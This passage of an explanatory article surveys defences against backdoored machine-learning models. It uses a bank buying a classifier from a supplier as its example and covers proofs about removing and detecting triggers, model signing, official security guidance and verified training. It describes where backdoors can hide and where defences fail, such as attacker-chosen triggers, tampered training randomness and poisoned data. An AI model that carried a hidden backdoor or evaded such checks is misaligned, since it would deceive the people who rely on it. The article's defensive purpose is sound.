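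Goldwasser and colleagues prove in this 2024 paper that the result hardly depends on which accurate model the supplier delivered, so a backdoor has almost no influence on it. The bank doesn't need access to the weights, and the proof holds even for undetectable backdoors.

The method loses precision because extending a line magnifies small errors. In the basic version, the model's ordinary errors must be 20n times smaller than the error the bank is willing to accept. With 20 numbers per customer, that is a factor of 400. If the correct scores contain only harmless random noise, a better version makes this factor grow roughly as n^0.9 instead of n. For curved relationships, described by polynomials of degree d, the factor is about (nd²)^d, ignoring constants, which is 6,400 with 20 numbers and degree 2.

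Another method builds an entirely new, clean model for some yes-or-no tasks, including those that a shallow decision tree can describe. The correct rule for such a task is a weighted sum of simple patterns, each of which depends on whether an odd or even number of certain variables are "yes". The defender queries the suspect model to find the patterns with large weights, then measures those weights again on trusted data. If the suspect model is accurate enough, the queries will reveal the important patterns, and the supplier can't influence the new weights. For n variables and trees about log n deep, the suspect model must be wrong on at most about one input in n², which is one in 10,000 when n is 100.

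Real models are far from meeting these conditions. The proofs assume that inputs are spread evenly over a known region, while real loan applications cluster around common incomes and amounts. They also assume that the right answers follow a simple rule, but people usually buy a neural network because they have no such rule. If credit scores were close to a weighted sum of 20 numbers, the bank could fit its own model to a modest number of past loans. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some assumption about the data is necessary, and they describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could one day work on real models.

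### Recognising a trigger as it arrives

The bank could also keep a suspect classifier if it could recognise doctored applications when customers submit them. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a game. The attacker chooses an honest model and a source of inputs, then receives a trigger drawn at random from that source. The attacker builds a second model that gives the wrong answer on the trigger but differs from the honest model on at most a share ε of inputs. The defender receives either the honest model with a random input or the backdoored model with its trigger, and has to say which.

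With unlimited computing time, the best defender fails with probability of about

VC × ε

apart from a constant factor. VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible a type of model is. It is the largest number of inputs for which models of that type can produce every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. If VC is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the defender fails roughly once in 1,000 games.

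The defender wins by training new models on the suspect model's answers to random inputs. Suppose at most one input in a million has a doctored answer (ε), and each new model learns from about 200,000 inputs. The chance that a given model's training set includes a doctored answer is then at most 20%, so most of the new models learn the rule without the backdoor. The new models vote on the input in question, and the defender raises the alarm if the majority disagrees with the suspect model.

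The exact version of this method takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast version exists for any type of model that a computer can learn quickly from examples. They also prove, under cryptographic assumptions that include obfuscation, that no fast defence works for every program that fits in a circuit of reasonable size. Large neural networks can contain such circuits, so if those assumptions hold, no fast defence works for all large networks. Defence might still be feasible for the networks that ordinary training produces.

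For decision trees, the defender can simply look at how the model reached its answer. A tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, and a rule that applies to only one rare input needs a long series. If inputs are spread evenly, a tree with 1,000 endpoints takes a random input through 30 or more questions at most

1,000 / 2³⁰

of the time, or about once in a million. The defender can therefore reject any input that takes that long, at no more cost than running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues hope for similar methods for other models, but they give an example of a logical formula with a backdoor in which no single step looks unusual, even on the trigger.

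The assumption that the trigger is random matters most in practice, because real attackers choose their own triggers. Christiano and colleagues say that defence is impossible in their game if the attacker can choose the trigger, since the defender then can't tell which of the two models is the original. The bank's situation is closer to the setting of *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, where the attacker can choose the input but can't influence which answers are correct.

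### Hashes, signatures and official advice

If neither detection nor removal is reliable, the buyer has to rely on the model's history. The simplest tool is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of a file changes. The buyer can compare the hash of a download with the one the publisher lists. This doesn't help if someone has taken over the publisher's page, because they can replace the file and the hash together. They can't forge a digital signature without also gaining control of the publisher's signing key or account.

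The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025. The software hashes every file in a model and signs the list of hashes, so replacing a chat template breaks the signature just as changing a weight would. A publisher can sign with its own key or through Sigstore, a service that ties each signature to an account and records it in a public log.

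A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key or account signed exactly these files, but not that the signer was honest. If Snoogle signed its backdoored classifier, the bank could at least prove later where the file came from.

Signing models is still far from routine in 2026, and even for NVIDIA's signed models, operators have to set up signature checking themselves. Rounding a model's weights also changes the file, so the original signature no longer applies to the rounded copy. The user then has to trust whoever did the rounding or repeat it.

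A publisher can also sign a record of the base model, data and code used to make a model. If a dataset later turns out to be poisoned, these records show which models were trained on it. But the trainer writes the records, and outsiders can rarely check them.

"Deploying AI Systems Securely" (April 2024), published by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, advises organisations to confirm the origin and integrity of model files with signatures and checksums, and to inspect imported models in a secure area before using them. Britain's voluntary "Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI" (January 2025) says developers should publish hashes of the model components they release, and anyone who uses a poorly documented model should be able to justify that choice. An organisation that followed this advice would probably catch a swapped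 file, but it could still accept a backdoor that the supplier had built in before signing.

### Proving that training was honest

A buyer who doesn't trust the trainer could ask for proof that training followed an agreed procedure. Cryptographers have designed proofs that let one computer check that another ran a long calculation correctly, without repeating it. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this a possible defence, but warn that producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself.

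The proof also has to cover the random numbers, because Snoogle can plant the backdoor in cosine networks by tampering with those alone. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the buyer supply the random numbers, the trainer prove that it drew them properly, or a group of servers generate them jointly.

The joint method works even if only one participant is honest. Each participant picks a list of random bits and publishes a sealed version that can't be changed. Once every sealed list is published, everyone opens theirs, and the group combines them position by position, writing 1 where the number of 1s is odd and 0 where it is even. One honest list makes the result random, because the others had to commit to theirs without seeing it. The group also needs a rule for participants who refuse to open their lists, since they could otherwise block results they didn't like.

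Even a complete proof of this kind helps only a buyer who already knows how the model should be trained and is just renting the computers. The bank, however, hired Snoogle for its expertise. If Snoogle also chooses the data and the training method, it can poison the data and then truthfully prove that it trained the model on that data. Goldwasser and colleagues call this case considerably harder and leave it for future work.

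### Who has to be trusted

The defences protect against different people:

| Defence | Dishonest trainer | Repository that swaps the file | Intermediary who alters the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer's signature, checked on download | No protection | Exposes the swap | Exposes any change, but also rejects honest conversions |
| Repeating a conversion from the signed original | No protection | Exposes the swap | Exposes any change beyond the conversion |
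| Verified training, including random numbers | Protects if the buyer sets the data and method | Needs a signature or hash as well | Needs a signature or hash as well |
| Fine-tuning, unlearning or pruning | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Removal with a proof | Only for simple tasks | Only for simple tasks | Only for simple tasks |

Most attacks in which an outsider edits a public model and uploads the result belong in the last column. Signatures protect against these with little effort, provided that the original publisher signs the model and the user checks the signature. Someone who deliberately downloads a modified model, such as one edited not to refuse requests, gives up this protection and has to trust whoever made the changes.

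An employee who edits the weights before the company signs them counts as a dishonest trainer, even if everyone else at the company is honest. The company can catch this much more easily than its customers can. It can record a hash of the weights when training ends and refuse to sign any file that doesn't match, which works as long as the employee can't change the record.
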